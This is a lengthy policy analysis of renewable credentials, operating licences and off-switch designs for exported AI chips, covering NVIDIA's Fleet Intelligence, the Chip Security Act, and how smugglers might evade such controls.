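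The conditions for renewal could come from the chip's export licence. For example, if the export licence named one buyer and one country, the issuer could refuse to renew the chip's operating licence after learning that the chip had gone elsewhere. CNAS also suggests denying renewal to a user who refuses a legally required check. Firmware updates could deliver early versions of this system to chips, as an extra precaution for exports to places with a high risk of diversion. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years of technical work to build adequate hardware security.

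An operating licence and an attestation credential could use the same evidence and renewal rule. However, a mistaken refusal harms an honest owner more under an operating licence, because the chip stops working instead of only losing its ability to attest to others. An issuer should therefore ask for stronger evidence before refusing to renew a licence than before refusing to renew a credential. CNAS says its plan would also need a way to track who owns each chip and some form of inspection, so it depends on the same imperfect records.

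### Fleet Intelligence and the dispute over feasibility

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software already collects some of this evidence. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as a service for monitoring the health of large GPU fleets and validating their integrity. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

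On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that NVIDIA will continue to check at customers' sites that shipped products are still there. Voltgrid News reports that the company gave no start date for the requirement.

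NVIDIA's leverage over these customers is commercial. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud companies must join NVIDIA's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A sales executive at one reseller told Martin that his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. The prospect of partner status or easier approval gives honest companies a reason to take part, but it does not stop chips already in smugglers' hands from attesting.

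Since lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, people have disputed whether a government could require location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises. Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

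Foster has a stake in the matter and is recalling private conversations, but other evidence supports the basic point. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the bill, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on NVIDIA's H100 chips. NVIDIA's decision to make overseas customers use Fleet Intelligence is stronger evidence, because the company is unlikely to enforce a rule that its own product could not support.

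The association's word "untested" is harder to dismiss, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner does not show how often the check would fail in ordinary data centres or whether it would withstand a determined smuggler. NVIDIA told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in but, according to Newsroom America, would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that tracking does not suit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. Central ownership records would address some of that criticism, but only a trial on a large fleet could show how many false alarms to expect.

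### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act was not yet law as of 5 December 2026, but it was close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A House committee had approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill.

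On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three bills in the defense bill, among them the Chip Security Act. Congress had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

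The bill has become more flexible over time. The original text in the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips themselves. A version from June 2026, which Representative Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered as an addition to the House defence bill, allows a year. It would require exported data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be any of these:

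- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that it still controls all the chips
- timed signals to a trusted landmark server
- another method that the Commerce Secretary finds convincing.

So under the June text, the department could accept audits alone, without ever requiring a location measurement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training and read the committee's March version, but the June text also uses "periodic".

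An expiring credential might qualify under the last option if the issuer renewed it only after receiving convincing evidence, but the bill does not provide for refusing renewal. When a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, the department's final rule may require someone to report the failure to BIS, after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The Secretary could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, the kind of record required for a renewal decision.

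Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June text says only that nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places). It also leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. On that wording, the bill doesn't order the department to have credentials refused, but it doesn't clearly ban the department from doing so under another law.

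Stricter rules could follow. Under the June text, the department would have to study possible improvements within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could later require those it found appropriate. Foster plans a separate bill in 2027, much closer to the CNAS proposal, that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect.

### A renewal without location evidence

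Suppose chip 6,250 belongs to a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur and renews on the weekly schedule described earlier. On Friday morning it requests next week's credential. Its firmware is current, its rollback counter is correct and the ownership record names the cloud company. But the landmark server in Singapore has received no reply from the chip all week.

A reply that placed the chip near Hong Kong would justify refusing renewal. If no reply comes, the landmark may have broken down, or the data centre may send renewals through a gateway that blocks other traffic. The chip may also be in China and renewing through a relay in Malaysia, with its owner blocking the timed signal because the reply would take too long.

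How strongly a failed check suggests diversion depends on how often legitimate chips also fail. Nobody has published that rate, so this example uses assumed numbers. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, 1,000 have been diverted. Of these, 950 are abroad and never reply in time, while 50 are with forbidden users in the approved country and pass. If 2% of the 99,000 legitimate chips also fail in a given week, the issuer will see 2,930 failures, about two-thirds of them from legitimate chips. Refusing to renew every chip that failed would stop 950 diverted chips but also cut off 1,980 legitimate ones.

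A second check would separate the groups much better, provided that honest failures are random. Only about 40 honest chips would fail twice in a row, so 96% of the chips still silent would be diverted. This is the main argument for granting a short credential first. The issuer's choices for chip 6,250, whose present credential expires at midnight on Sunday, are:

| Decision | If the chip is still in Kuala Lumpur | If the chip is in China |
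|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It cannot attest from Monday until the owner fixes the fault | It can attest for up to 3 more days |
| Grant a three-day credential | It keeps attesting until Wednesday night while the owner fixes the fault | It can attest for up to 6 more days |
| Renew for a week and refer to an inspector | It keeps attesting, but the owner has to receive a visit | It can attest for up to 10 more days, or longer if the visit takes weeks to arrange |

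The three-day credential seems the best first step. If investigators typically take months to find a diverted chip, three extra days add little harm, and an honest owner gets time to repair a gateway. The chip would have to hide the unusual expiry date with a range proof. The issuer would also need to limit how many short credentials it granted in a row, or a smuggler could keep renewing them indefinitely.

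If chip 6,250 was still not responding on Wednesday, the issuer could refer it to an inspector and keep issuing it short-lived credentials until a fixed deadline for the visit. It would refuse renewal if the owner turned the inspector away or could not produce the chip. Both September reports likewise use location checks to decide where to look more closely.

An honest site, such as a data centre with no outside connection, may fail every week for the same reason, and repeating the check does not help. The issuer should agree on other evidence with the owners of such sites at enrolment, such as an inspection every six months. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act's option for these sites is periodic audits. Inspectors could check hundreds of chips in one visit, but the issuer would have no new evidence of where those chips were between visits.

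## What happens to a chip when its renewal lapses?

A chip whose attestation credential has expired computes as well as before. Other parties can refuse to deal with it, but its owner can keep using it. If the chip also needs an operating licence, it stops or slows down when the licence runs out, even if nobody is checking.

The difference matters most for a smuggler with a private data centre, who may never have to prove anything to anyone.

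### When only verifiers refuse

What a chip loses with its credential depends on who asks for one. Four kinds of refusal seem possible, though none is yet in force for expiring chip credentials:

- Customers who rent confidential computing could reject the chip, as the hospital in the earlier example would.
- A company that supplies a proprietary model in encrypted form could withhold the key to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
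- The manufacturer could refuse to supply new drivers and firmware.
- A cloud company could keep the chip off the fast network that joins its chips into a cluster.

A smuggler who trains models on a private cluster, or runs a model whose weights anyone can download, needs nothing on this list except the updates, and may be able to get those from another customer who has downloaded them. Withholding security fixes is probably the least attractive of the four, because it also leaves honest owners exposed if their chips lapse by accident.

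A refusal doesn't undo earlier approvals, so a chip that received the key to a model on Friday could keep the decrypted weights in memory after its credential expired on Sunday.

### An operating licence in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes how existing chips might enforce an operating licence after a firmware update. The licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It contains the device ID of one chip, a licence ID and a compute allowance, measured in clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's work). The chip keeps a meter of the cycles it has left:

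1. When it starts up, the chip looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and the device ID. The licence ID must be higher than that of any licence it has already used.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the licence ID and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

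Without a valid licence, the chip reports an error and does no computation. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in 6.8 days, so a licence of that size would suit roughly weekly renewal.

The chip needs somewhere safe to record the licences it has used, or its owner could load the same file again. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because an owner could restore an old copy of its contents. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses like those that already prevent a return to old firmware, since a blown fuse cannot be reset. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used one, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences, or about eight years with monthly ones.

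A chip with no spare secure memory can generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign a licence for that number. The owner then needs a new licence from the regulator after every restart.

In the basic design, switching off the chip also wipes the meter, so the owner loses whatever remained of the current licence. Storing several licences in advance reduces the risk of an interruption but, as with credentials, lengthens the exposure window. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators ask for signed evidence that the chip has used its old ones.

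NVIDIA's public documentation implies that its H100 chip has the main security features the design requires, although it does not show how much secure memory is free. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. Petrie thought the work was probably simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the design does not need to distinguish between kinds of computation.

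A chip with no internet connection could also renew its licence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes delivering licences on a physical drive and suggests that a regulator could require reports of the chip's activity or location in return for each one. Neither that proposal nor Petrie's uses anonymous credentials. Combining either with anonymous credentials would mean issuing both a credential to show to verifiers and a licence for the chip itself at each renewal.

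### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading enforcement across thousands of small circuits called security blocks, whereas a firmware design relies on a few central parts of the chip. Each block disables a simple but essential piece of logic, such as an adder or a switch that routes data, unless the block has received a recent licence.

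Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its piece of the chip until another licence arrives.

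Petrie chose this arrangement because an issuer can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place, so the issuer revokes the chip by withholding its renewal instead.

Petrie estimates that ten thousand blocks would take up 0.5% of an H100's area. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors per block, because a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and the rest of the block is small. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, which is also 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Unlike the firmware version, this design requires new chips.

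An owner might hope that a block would eventually repeat a random number for which an old licence existed. Petrie puts the chance at about 1 in 10²⁵, assuming that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each had used two licences a day per block for five years. (Those figures multiply to 3.65 trillion licences, not the 36 trillion in the paper, so the chance is really ten times smaller.)

The issuer would have far more to sign than with attestation credentials. If 100,000 chips had 10,000 blocks each, one round of renewals would require a billion licences. Spread over a week, that is about 1,650 signatures a second, compared with one every six seconds for attestation credentials. A large server installation could manage this, but the volume would make it harder to plan for recovery from an outage.

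### Keeping time without trusting the owner

A verifier uses its own clock to check whether an attestation credential has expired, but a chip that limits itself has no verifier. If the chip took the time from its server, the owner could keep the licence from expiring by repeatedly setting the server's clock back.

A protected clock inside the chip would solve this, but it would have to resist tampering and keep running when the chip was off. Petrie's meters avoid the need for a clock by measuring use instead of time. In the firmware design, a chip uses none of its licences while it is switched off. In the embedded design, even a chip that is on uses little of its allowance if it has little work to do. The exposure window therefore has no fixed length in days. If an issuer stops renewing a chip that has an allowance for seven days of continuous work, an owner who runs it for half of each day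 can keep using it for two weeks.

That may be acceptable to an exporter, who presumably cares more about how much computing a diverted chip does than when. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes measuring the allowance in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic of AI training, which would limit computation more directly. Clock cycles are easier to count and closer to running time.

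A meter doesn't stop the owner from loading the same licence twice. To prevent this, the chip needs either a permanent record of used licences or a fresh random challenge that only a new licence can satisfy. Petrie also describes a version of the security block that combines a permanent ID with a counter that blows one fuse for each licence. About 2,000 fuses per block would cover daily licences for five years. This design doesn't need a random number generator, whose quality is hard to check.

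A fresh challenge shows that the issuer signed the licence after the chip issued the challenge, but not how long ago. An owner could hold the licence for months before loading it, provided the chip stayed on and kept the same challenge open. The issuer could reduce the benefit of waiting by granting small allowances.

### NVIDIA's licences for virtual GPUs

NVIDIA already slows down GPUs that lack a licence, though it does so to collect fees. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, and each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server.

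NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* sets out what happens to a graphics workstation that starts up and cannot get one:

| Time since start-up | Effect |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full performance |
| After 20 minutes | Graphics limited to 15 frames a second, and programs that use CUDA slow down |
| After 24 hours | Graphics limited to 3 frames a second, and CUDA stops working |

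Most AI programs use NVIDIA's chips through its CUDA software, so after 24 hours the GPU can no longer run them. A newer NVIDIA guide keeps both deadlines.

The version for AI work has different limits. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a machine that has never obtained a licence drops to an idle level of computing after 20 minutes. A machine that had a licence and then lost contact with the server keeps its full performance for seven days by default, though customers who run their own licence server can choose a different period. An issuer of chip licences could make the same distinction, since it has more reason to give extra time to a chip that was in good standing last week than to one that has never enrolled.

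NVIDIA's system depends on clocks, and honest customers sometimes can't get a licence because of a clock error. NVIDIA's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026) explains that a machine cannot obtain a licence if its clock and the server's differ by more than ten minutes. A common cause is a computer that fails to adjust for daylight saving time. NVIDIA classifies this as "not a bug" because the check is meant to stop customers from winding back their clocks. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* also warns that a clock set too far back may prevent a machine from getting a licence.

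Renewal can also fail for reasons unrelated to clocks. NVIDIA's *Licensing Issues* describes firewalls that block the licence server and customers who run out of licences. New drivers can also fail to work with an old licence server. A machine that borrows a licence on the last day of a customer's entitlement may be unable to renew it, even though machines that borrowed theirs a day earlier move to the next entitlement without trouble. An issuer of weekly chip credentials would need to test for similar faults at each change of epoch.

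NVIDIA lets customers run up to nine licence servers on their own premises, so that another can take over if one fails. Isolated machines can use a licence file stored locally. The files that authorise newer on-site servers are valid for three years. That is reasonable for a paying customer but far too long for an exporter worried about diversion.

NVIDIA's licensing system is good evidence that data centres will tolerate licences that slow down a GPU when they lapse. It is much weaker evidence that such licences would work against smugglers, because the limits are in software and most customers have no reason to try to bypass them. For some deployments, including some that run directly on a physical GPU, NVIDIA relies on the contract alone to enforce the licence. In those cases, its status command reports that the product is licensed even if no server has issued a licence.

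### Vehicles that revoke themselves

Research on connected cars offers a more carefully tested way to cut off a device that tries to avoid revocation. Cars can exchange signed messages about road hazards and their own speed and position, under temporary identities called pseudonyms that protect drivers' privacy. If a car sends false warnings, other cars need to stop accepting its messages quickly.

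*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each car a trusted component, a protected processor that holds its signing keys. A revocation authority regularly broadcasts a signed message, called a heartbeat, with the current time and a list of revoked pseudonyms. The trusted component has no clock of its own and moves its internal time forward only when it receives a heartbeat. If one of its pseudonyms is on the list, it stops signing.

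A malicious car could block the heartbeats before they reached the trusted component. The component's internal time would then stop advancing, and it would put that old time on every message it signed. Other cars reject any message whose timestamp is older than a fixed window, T.

This limits how long the malicious car can remain active after revocation to at most 2T. Suppose the authority revokes it at noon and T is 30 seconds. The car blocks every later heartbeat, so the latest time it can put on a message is noon. Another car rejects such messages once its own internal time passes 12:00:30. That car's time may lag behind the authority's by up to 30 seconds, so it stops accepting the false messages by 12:01:00 at the latest.

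The component also shuts itself off if it receives any message dated more than T ahead of its internal time, so a car that has blocked heartbeats for longer than T can't return to normal by accepting a new heartbeat. The authority can therefore remove each pseudonym from the list after T, which keeps the list short.

Scopelliti and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. They proved that, for any T, no car accepts a message from a revoked car once the receiving car's internal time is more than T past the decision to revoke. The limit of 2T follows if honest cars' internal time never lags by more than T. The proof assumes that attackers cannot break into the trusted component.

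They also ran simulations with 400 cars, a tenth of them malicious, and a T of 30 seconds. The simulated network dropped 40% of the heartbeats and delayed another 40%. Half of the revocations took effect within 17 seconds when cars passed on heartbeats honestly, and within 32 seconds when malicious cars blocked any heartbeat that named them. Even with blocking, 99% took effect in less than 40 seconds, well inside the 60-second limit. When the other cars also checked senders against the latest list, the median fell from 32 seconds to 20. These figures exclude cars that had stopped sending before they were revoked.

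Scopelliti and colleagues think the method could work beyond vehicles, and AI chips could use parts of it. The issuer could send a heartbeat listing the serial numbers of revoked chips, and each chip would check the list for its own number without revealing it. Verifiers would reject any attestation with an old heartbeat timestamp. With T set to two days, a revoked chip would lose the ability to attest within four days.

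However, the scheme would not stop a smuggled cluster from computing. A malicious car's messages look stale to the honest cars around it, whose time keeps moving. If a smuggler blocked heartbeats for a whole cluster, every chip's time would stop at about the same point, so the chips' messages would still look fresh to one another. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a variant in which the trusted component shuts off if it receives no heartbeat for a period T, but that requires a trusted clock. One of Petrie's meters could perhaps replace the clock, with each heartbeat granting a limited number of cycles.

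Cars that should not be revoked can also lose their credentials. A car that has been out of range for too long may shut itself off when it next receives a message, and the authority then has to restore it. A shorter T makes revocation faster but causes more of these accidental shutoffs. For vehicles that have been switched off for a long time, Scopelliti and colleagues recommend updating the time and checking for revocation together. A chip returning from two months in a warehouse would need the same combined update and check.

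### Stop, slow down or restrict

An exporter that wanted a lapse to affect the chip itself would have several options:

| Effect of a lapse | Smuggler with a private cluster | Honest owner during an outage | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of attestation only | Carries on as before | Keeps current work, but may be unable to start confidential jobs | An attestation credential |
| Restricted mode | Keeps the permitted uses | Keeps the permitted uses | A way to tell permitted work from other work |
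| Slowing | Keeps a small part of the chip's performance | Can save work and run tests | A protected meter and speed limit |
| Immediate stop | Loses the use of the chip | Loses the use of the chip and any unsaved work | A protected meter and off-switch |

Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, a US research institute, under which an unlicensed GPU would fall to 1% of its performance. At that level, the 2,400 smuggled chips mentioned earlier would do the work of 24, and a month of training would take more than eight years. For a serious AI project, this is almost as severe as a complete stop. Ansari notes that Intel already sells a product, Intel On Demand, that uses technology similar to the proposal's to switch on features of its processors.

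Slowing a chip whose renewal has lapsed is easier on an honest owner than disabling it. The chip still responds, so a technician can diagnose the problem, and the owner can copy the model out of its memory, provided the limit slows arithmetic more than data transfer. Slowing therefore seems the better default unless even 1% of the fleet would be dangerous.

A restricted mode could disrupt users even less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could always allow a basic set of safe actions and require a current licence only for others, such as very large training runs. A hospital could then keep using a small diagnostic model during an outage. It is hard, however, to define the safe set in terms a chip can enforce. A chip can count operations or limit its connections to other chips, but it cannot easily distinguish a medical model from any other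 model of the same size. A smuggler could also use the chip for anything the restricted mode allows.

Petrie's embedded design is less suited to gradual limits, because halting some of a chip's blocks makes it give wrong answers rather than slow ones. An issuer could add a firmware speed limit that takes effect a few days before the blocks halt. NVIDIA similarly sets two deadlines for graphics workstations, which slow down at the first and nearly stop a day later.

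### A four-day outage during a training run

Suppose a company is training a model on 10,000 chips, all due to renew from the start of Friday. The issuer's service fails at that moment and returns four days later, at the start of Tuesday.

With a seven-day grace period, the chips are covered until the end of the following Thursday, and the company needs to do nothing except watch the news from the issuer. With a three-day grace period, every chip lapses at midnight on Sunday and stays lapsed for the whole of Monday. What that costs depends on the effect of a lapse:

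- Under an immediate stop, the company loses 240,000 chip-hours, or $720,000 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. If it saves the model once an hour and gets no warning, it also loses up to an hour of earlier work.
- At 1% of normal speed, the chips do about 14 minutes' worth of training all day.
- In a restricted mode, training probably stops, but the company might be able to use the chips for smaller jobs.
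- If the chips lose only their attestation, training continues until something breaks.

The last case can be worse than it looks, because a single faulty chip in a large run often forces the whole job to restart from its last saved state. If this happens at random, once every six hours on average, and the restarted machines must attest before they can get the keys to the model, the run would get through about six hours of work on Monday before stopping until Tuesday. It would have less than a 2% chance of completing the full day. The company could avoid most of this loss by letting machines that had already attested keep their keys through a restart of the job, and by having spare machines ready before the deadline.

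Spreading the renewal dates over the week would not have kept this run going. Only about 1,430 of the 10,000 chips' credentials would expire on Monday, but the first would expire just after midnight. Training on this scale usually needs every chip at every step, so the company would have to reorganise the job to run on fewer chips.

The longer grace period also adds four days to every exposure window, which matters little where diversion takes months to detect but more when a key is stolen.

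Even a seven-day grace period would not help a chip that lost its allowance by restarting. In Petrie's embedded design, every block returns to zero when the power goes off. If a fault every six hours forced the company to restart one eight-chip server, 16 servers, or 128 chips, would be stuck by the end of the outage. The company would need about 128 spare chips, already switched on and licensed. The firmware design handles this better if the chip has an unused licence in its memory.

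Petrie recommends that licences last for days so that owners have time to restore communication, and suggests satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. These backups would help if the network failed, but if the issuer's signing system went down, the only remedy would be a second signing site.

### Warnings, checkpoints and re-enrolment

The company in this example has three days to prepare if it knows that the renewals have failed. NVIDIA's virtual GPU tools show the licence's expiry date, log failed renewals and, on Windows, display pop-up warnings. A chip's server should alert the company at the first failed renewal, since the grace period has already begun by then. The job scheduler could also avoid starting jobs that would run past the expiry date.

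The server should keep trying to renew, but not too often. In a sample log in NVIDIA's guide, a machine that cannot reach its licence server retries about every 13 seconds. If 100,000 chips retried at that rate, the issuer would receive about 7,700 requests a second while recovering from an outage. Waiting longer after each failure, and varying the wait randomly, would spread out the requests.

Shortly before the deadline, the company should save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and everything else needed to resume training) and then pause the job before the chips halt. A chip that halts without warning may leave the latest results stuck in its memory, and one whose security blocks are failing might write errors into the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is encrypted, the company must also make sure it can recover the key, because a key released only to chips with valid credentials will be unavailable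 until the issuer returns.

Once the service is back, a lapsed chip can renew as usual with its permanent device key. At ten renewals a second, all 10,000 chips would have new credentials in about 17 minutes. A chip needs to enrol again only if it has lost the secret that its credentials cover, for instance because it deleted the secret after revoking itself.

The issuer should require more evidence before renewing a chip after a long absence. A four-day lapse during a known outage is not suspicious, but a chip that returns after six months may have changed hands, so the issuer could require a new location check and confirmation of the owner. If the issuer refuses to renew, it should send a signed notice giving the reason, so that the owner doesn't mistake the refusal for a broken connection and spend the grace period waiting for service to return.

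## Can a diverted or compromised chip escape the scheme?

The easiest way to escape the scheme is to use the chip privately, because an owner who never has to show anyone a credential loses nothing when it expires. An operating licence can restrict private use, but only if the owner cannot defeat the controls inside the chip. Smugglers and thieves could also renew through a front company, copy a chip's key or stockpile credentials, and the issuer has only a partial defence against each.

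### Private use

A smuggler's private cluster has no verifier to reject chips with expired credentials. Ansari notes the same limit for cloud companies, which already make wide use of their power to cut off customers but cannot cut off computers that people run on their own premises.

A chip that has been refused renewal can still prove that it is genuine, because it keeps its device key and NVIDIA's certificate for that key. Anyone with a copy of NVIDIA's root certificate can check its signatures. A customer in China could rent a smuggled GPU, confirm that it was real and ran approved firmware, and ignore the expired credential. If NVIDIA revoked the chip's certificate, the customer could also skip checking whether it had been revoked.

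Once a smuggled chip's credential expires, its owner cannot rent it to customers who require a current credential and cannot easily sell it back into the legitimate market. But a buyer who wants the chip for a private cluster has little reason to pay less for it.

Investigators would have to find such a cluster by other means. Ansari describes looking for undeclared data centres by their electricity use or by their heat in infrared images. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and a small cluster may not stand out. If each chip and its cooling drew one kilowatt, 2,400 smuggled chips would draw 2.4 megawatts, less than many factories use.

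### Front companies that renew for absent chips

A front company can keep renewing chips that it has already passed on. The Super Micro case, in which smugglers allegedly showed inspectors replica servers, shows how large such an operation can be. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using false documents that named it as the end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

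One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. In another case, the US Department of Justice announced charges against the owner of a technology company over more than $300 million worth of GPU servers (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026).

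If the servers' chips had needed weekly renewal, the replicas would not have been enough, because a replica cannot sign anything. The company would have needed signatures from the real chips in China, but it could have obtained them by relaying messages between those chips and the issuer. Every signature would have been genuine and every request would have come from the company's own address, so the company would have appeared compliant to the issuer.

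Timing a signal between a landmark server and the chips could reveal that they are not where they are supposed to be. But O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that a private cable or satellite link can return replies faster than the ordinary internet. This could fool an issuer that estimates distance from typical internet delays, though not one that uses only the limit set by the speed of light. They suggest taking many measurements from many landmarks.

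Timing cannot help if the chips stay in place and the front company lets a forbidden customer use them. The issuer then depends on ownership and customer records, which insiders can falsify. Prosecutors allege that the defendants, including a co-founder of the manufacturer, helped prepare false records to get the orders approved internally. An issuer that relied on the manufacturer's records would have received the same false information.

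### One device key on many machines

Someone who extracts a chip's device key can renew its credential without the chip. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), physical access is enough to extract attestation keys from some processors that keep them in main memory, including some of Intel's. NVIDIA fuses its device keys into the GPU, so those attacks do not carry over directly. A laboratory might still be able to extract the GPU keys, but designers often assume that they are safe. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about AI models, treats the H100 as trustworthy and leaves physical attacks out of scope.

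O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner could also load the key onto a second chip in an approved place, and the second chip would then answer timed signals for the first.

The issuer can detect some copies by allowing each device key only one renewal per epoch. Suppose a thief copies chip 4,017's device key to 49 other machines, and each of the 50 requests a week 9 credential for its own secret. The issuer signs the first request. When the second arrives, the issuer can see from its records that this key has already been used to renew for week 9.

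An uncompromised chip might also request a renewal twice because the issuer's reply was lost. It would send the same commitment again, and the issuer could safely resend the same signature. A different commitment means either that the chip has lost its secret and is starting over, or that another machine has its key. The issuer cannot tell from the messages which has happened or which machine is the real chip, so it would have to suspend the key and ask the owner to show the hardware to an inspector.

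If the thief renews first, the issuer refuses to renew the honest chip. This is hard on the owner, but the owner's complaint alerts the issuer to the theft, though an owner who had copied the key deliberately would not complain.

The rule has a larger gap, because only one of the 50 machines needs to renew. A thief who has the device key outside the chip can create the credential's secret in ordinary software and share the secret and signature with the other machines. The issuer then sees one normal renewal a week, while all 50 machines anonymously show the same credential.

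### Limiting the number of anonymous showings

In *How to Win the Clone Wars*, Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) designed a credential for problems like this, such as an attacker using a captured sensor's keys to send false data in bulk, or many players sharing one game licence. Their method, periodic n-times anonymous authentication, lets a holder authenticate anonymously up to n times in each period. Using the credential again in the same period can reveal the holder's identity.

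Neither their paper nor the other method below concerns AI chips, so the following is an adaptation. The credential covers the chip's secret, s, and a second secret whose public key, Q, the issuer records beside the device key. The chip numbers its showings in epoch e with a counter, i, that runs from 0 to n − 1. The verifier sends a random number, c, and the chip returns two points with its proof:

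N = F(0, e, i)

M = Q + c·F(1, e, i)

F is a function that only a machine with s can compute:

F(0, e, i) = H ÷ (s + x)

Here H is a fixed public point and x is a single number that encodes the three values in the brackets. The results look random to everyone else, so N and M do not identify the chip. The zero-knowledge proof shows that the chip computed both correctly from the secrets the issuer signed, and that i is below n.

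There are only n possible values of N for each credential in an epoch. If the chip and its copies make n + 1 showings between them, at least two must have the same N. Those two showings used different random numbers, c and c′, and so have different values of M. Anyone who has both can calculate:

F(1, e, i) = (M − M′) ÷ (c − c′)

Q = M − c·F(1, e, i)

For example, in ordinary numbers, let Q be 7 and F(1, e, i) be 5. If the verifiers choose 2 and 4, the two values of M are 7 + 2 × 5 = 17 and 7 + 4 × 5 = 27. The values of M differ by 10 and the verifiers' choices differ by 2, so F(1, e, i) is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and Q is 17 − 2 × 5 = 7. The issuer looks up Q and finds the device key.

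If 50 machines use copies of the same credential and all start their counters at zero, the second one to attest repeats a counter value and exposes the copying. The machines can avoid this by dividing the allowance among themselves. If the weekly limit, n, is 1,000, each machine could attest 20 times a week without a repeat. The issuer should therefore set n only slightly above what an honest chip needs. If some honest chips attest hundreds of times a week, even that limit leaves room for sharing.

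In the original scheme, the allowance refills every period without any contact with the issuer, so a chip that is refused renewal could keep attesting indefinitely. An exporter would have to change this, and could do so by adding an expiry date to the signed values.

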